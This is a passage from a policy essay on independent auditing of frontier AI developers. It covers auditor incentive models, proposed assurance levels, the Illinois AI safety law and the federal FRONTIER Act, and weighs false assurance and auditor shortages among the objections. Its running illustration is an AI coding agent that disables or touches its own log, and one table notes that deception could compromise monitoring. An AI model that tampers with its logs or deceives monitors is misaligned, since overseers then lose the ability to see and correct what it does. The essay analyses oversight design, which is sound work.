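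Vigilant incentives depend on the government finding out what auditors miss, and in the model it always does. If it found out only some of the time, a bad auditor would often keep its payment. With this change to the example, investing is profitable only if the payment multiplied by the share of missed cases the government discovers is more than one unit. With a payment of 1.2 units, the government would have to discover at least 83% of the missed cases. If it discovered half of them, the payment would have to exceed two units. Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to monitor AI companies independently, which is hard for the same reasons that auditing them is.

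The model also covers how much effort auditors make, not whether they report what they find. No auditor in it finds a problem and keeps quiet, and Bova and colleagues list collusion between auditors and companies as a problem for later work. In the 2024 version of *Both eyes open*, the benefits of paying auditors were weaker with about ten AI companies than with 50, which matters because a small group of developers makes the most advanced AI.

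The argument against bounties probably applies better to real audits. Bova and colleagues warn that an auditor paid for each problem has a reason to exaggerate or invent some, especially when companies are behaving well. They add that a reputation for catching companies can work as a bounty if it brings in future business. An evaluator that gets more donations or media coverage for alarming results has much the same incentive.

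### Proposals for auditing AI companies

In May 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* set out how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The paper considers voluntary reviews, which Anthropic and the company G42 had already committed to commissioning. A compliance review doesn't assess the quality of the framework itself, so a developer could pass even if its framework didn't mention monitoring its agents.

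The paper describes three versions. In the most modest, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the developer announces only that a review took place, which would give readers no reason to trust it more. The review doesn't delay any of the developer's actions, whatever the firm finds. In the most thorough version, experts in AI risks join the accountants every year, examine technical systems and interview staff. The developer publishes a summary and holds back certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in the most important areas.

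Interviewing staff helps because they sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, according to research the paper cites. The engineer might mention the log to someone who asks him directly, even if he would never call a hotline.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes a more ambitious scheme. Auditors would examine the whole company, because one safe product doesn't show that the company is safe. An auditor might find that the public version of the coding agent never touches its log, but that the version the developer's own staff use, which has wider permissions, does. The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

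| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months; remote access to a model and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews and samples of test logs | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
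| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The proposal recommends the first level for advanced AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January it described the third and fourth as not yet feasible. The cost estimates are rough, but even $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, so cost is a weak objection to auditing companies of that size.

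The proposed independence rules get stricter at each level. At the first level, auditors must disclose conflicts of interest. At the second, they must also spread their income across clients and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. At the third, someone other than the developer must pay them. This would remove one reason for leniency, but it leaves open who chooses the auditor. The proposal also includes standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

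If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about whatever it couldn't see. Financial auditors have similar rules. This rule would remove much of the benefit of hiding a problem, but only if auditors dared to apply it to a client.

Some of the proposal's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could win audit work if governments adopted it. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for such audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and current and former non-executive staff of AI developers. Brundage told Fortune that large customers might demand audits before they buy AI models. A customer that insisted on a particular auditor would also limit the developer's ability to shop around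 for an auditor.

### The Illinois law

Illinois was the third American state to impose safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The audit is close to a compliance review, in which the auditor checks whether the developer has published an adequately detailed safety framework, followed it and made the required disclosures.

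The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules forbid the most obvious conflicts, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

The auditor must receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. It reports any important departures from the law's requirements, assesses the developer's internal controls and names everyone who worked on the audit. The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the state. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The Act gives the state no right to an unredacted copy, so the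 state depends on the developer to apply these rules honestly.

The Act has no licensing scheme, inspections or back-checks for auditors. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the Act sets no fine for an auditor that writes a false report. Such an auditor could still lose its reputation or face a lawsuit under other laws. Under this Act alone, though, F is zero, so any gain would make leniency worthwhile.

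### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill in Congress that could replace the Illinois law, would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit on nearly the same terms as in Illinois. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

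A licensed verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough and whether the developer follows them. It would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. This would prevent the developer from softening a finding before the government saw it, unless the verifier had already discussed a draft with the developer. The verifier would have to describe any important limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model.

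The department could also back-check a verifier by ordering a new assessment to reproduce its findings. The bill doesn't require a different organisation to carry out the new assessment. It also doesn't set a share of reports to check, so the effect of this power would depend on how often the department used it.

The main penalty is losing the licence. A verifier would lose it if models it had verified lacked acceptable protection, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles vigilant incentives, because the verifier keeps its business by reporting what it should have found. It also makes F large, since a verifier without a licence would lose all of this work. But the bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and until a disaster occurred, the department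 might find it hard to prove that a verifier had misjudged this.

The bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might take the work without some protection. But this protection would also remove a penalty for careless verification, so nearly all penalties would have to come from the department.

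| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the auditor? | Who gets the full report? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy | Nobody under the Act |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer and, it seems, the Commerce Department | Nobody named in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verification | The developer, from among licensed organisations | The developer and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |
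| Financial audits of US public companies | The board's audit committee, with the company's money | The company; investors see the auditor's opinion | The PCAOB |

In every row, the audited company or its board chooses the auditor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw in the FRONTIER Act and similar state schemes, including a pilot in Connecticut that may approve up to five verifiers. The paper proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer might have to pay for damage from a danger it overlooked, so it would want to know about unwelcome findings.

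Insurance would work best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. An insurer can't lose more than it has, so it would have less reason to care whether a very large disaster became even larger. It could also respond to an unwelcome finding by raising the premium and telling nobody else. A law could fix this second problem by requiring insurers to share serious findings with a regulator.

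### The case against requiring audits

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety has few that everyone accepts. Auditors may therefore check whatever is easy to check, such as whether a document exists. Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer could replace "our monitors will detect any agent that disables its log", which an auditor can test, with "we monitor agents as appropriate", which is almost impossible to break. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

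There may also be too few qualified auditors. If ten developers each needed eight specialists for five months a year, the audits would occupy about 33 specialists full-time. They would have to come from the same small pool that supplies developers' safety teams, government institutes and existing evaluators, and rules on conflicts of interest would exclude many people in it. A shortage would make it harder to take a licence away from a bad auditor. The FRONTIER Act would delay the duty to hire a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one with room for clients, and would require yearly reports to Congress on the market for verifiers.

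A compulsory audit could make staff more guarded. In Illinois, an auditor's finding that a developer broke its framework is in effect grounds for a fine, so the developer's lawyers may want to control what engineers tell the auditor. People on the state computer projects hid problems from their auditors, which suggests that the danger is real. Developers have also resisted the burden of audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry criticism of the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal bill.

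False assurance may be the most serious objection, and Apollo Research listed it among the limits of auditing in 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer in five has seriously broken its framework, and that audits catch 60% of these breaches and never accuse an innocent developer. If auditors report everything they catch, a developer that passes still has a 9% chance of a hidden breach. If they report only half of what they catch, the chance is 15%, not much lower than the 20% a customer would assume without an audit. A hospital or bank that took the pass as proof of safety might give the agent more freedom than it would give an unaudited one, and end up worse off.

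These objections apply more strongly to an audit requirement alone than to one that includes checks on the auditors. Before 2028, Illinois could reduce the danger of false assurance by amending its law to require auditors to send their full reports to the state and a second auditor to repeat part of a few randomly chosen audits. Even a few repeats would begin to show how much the first auditors leave out.
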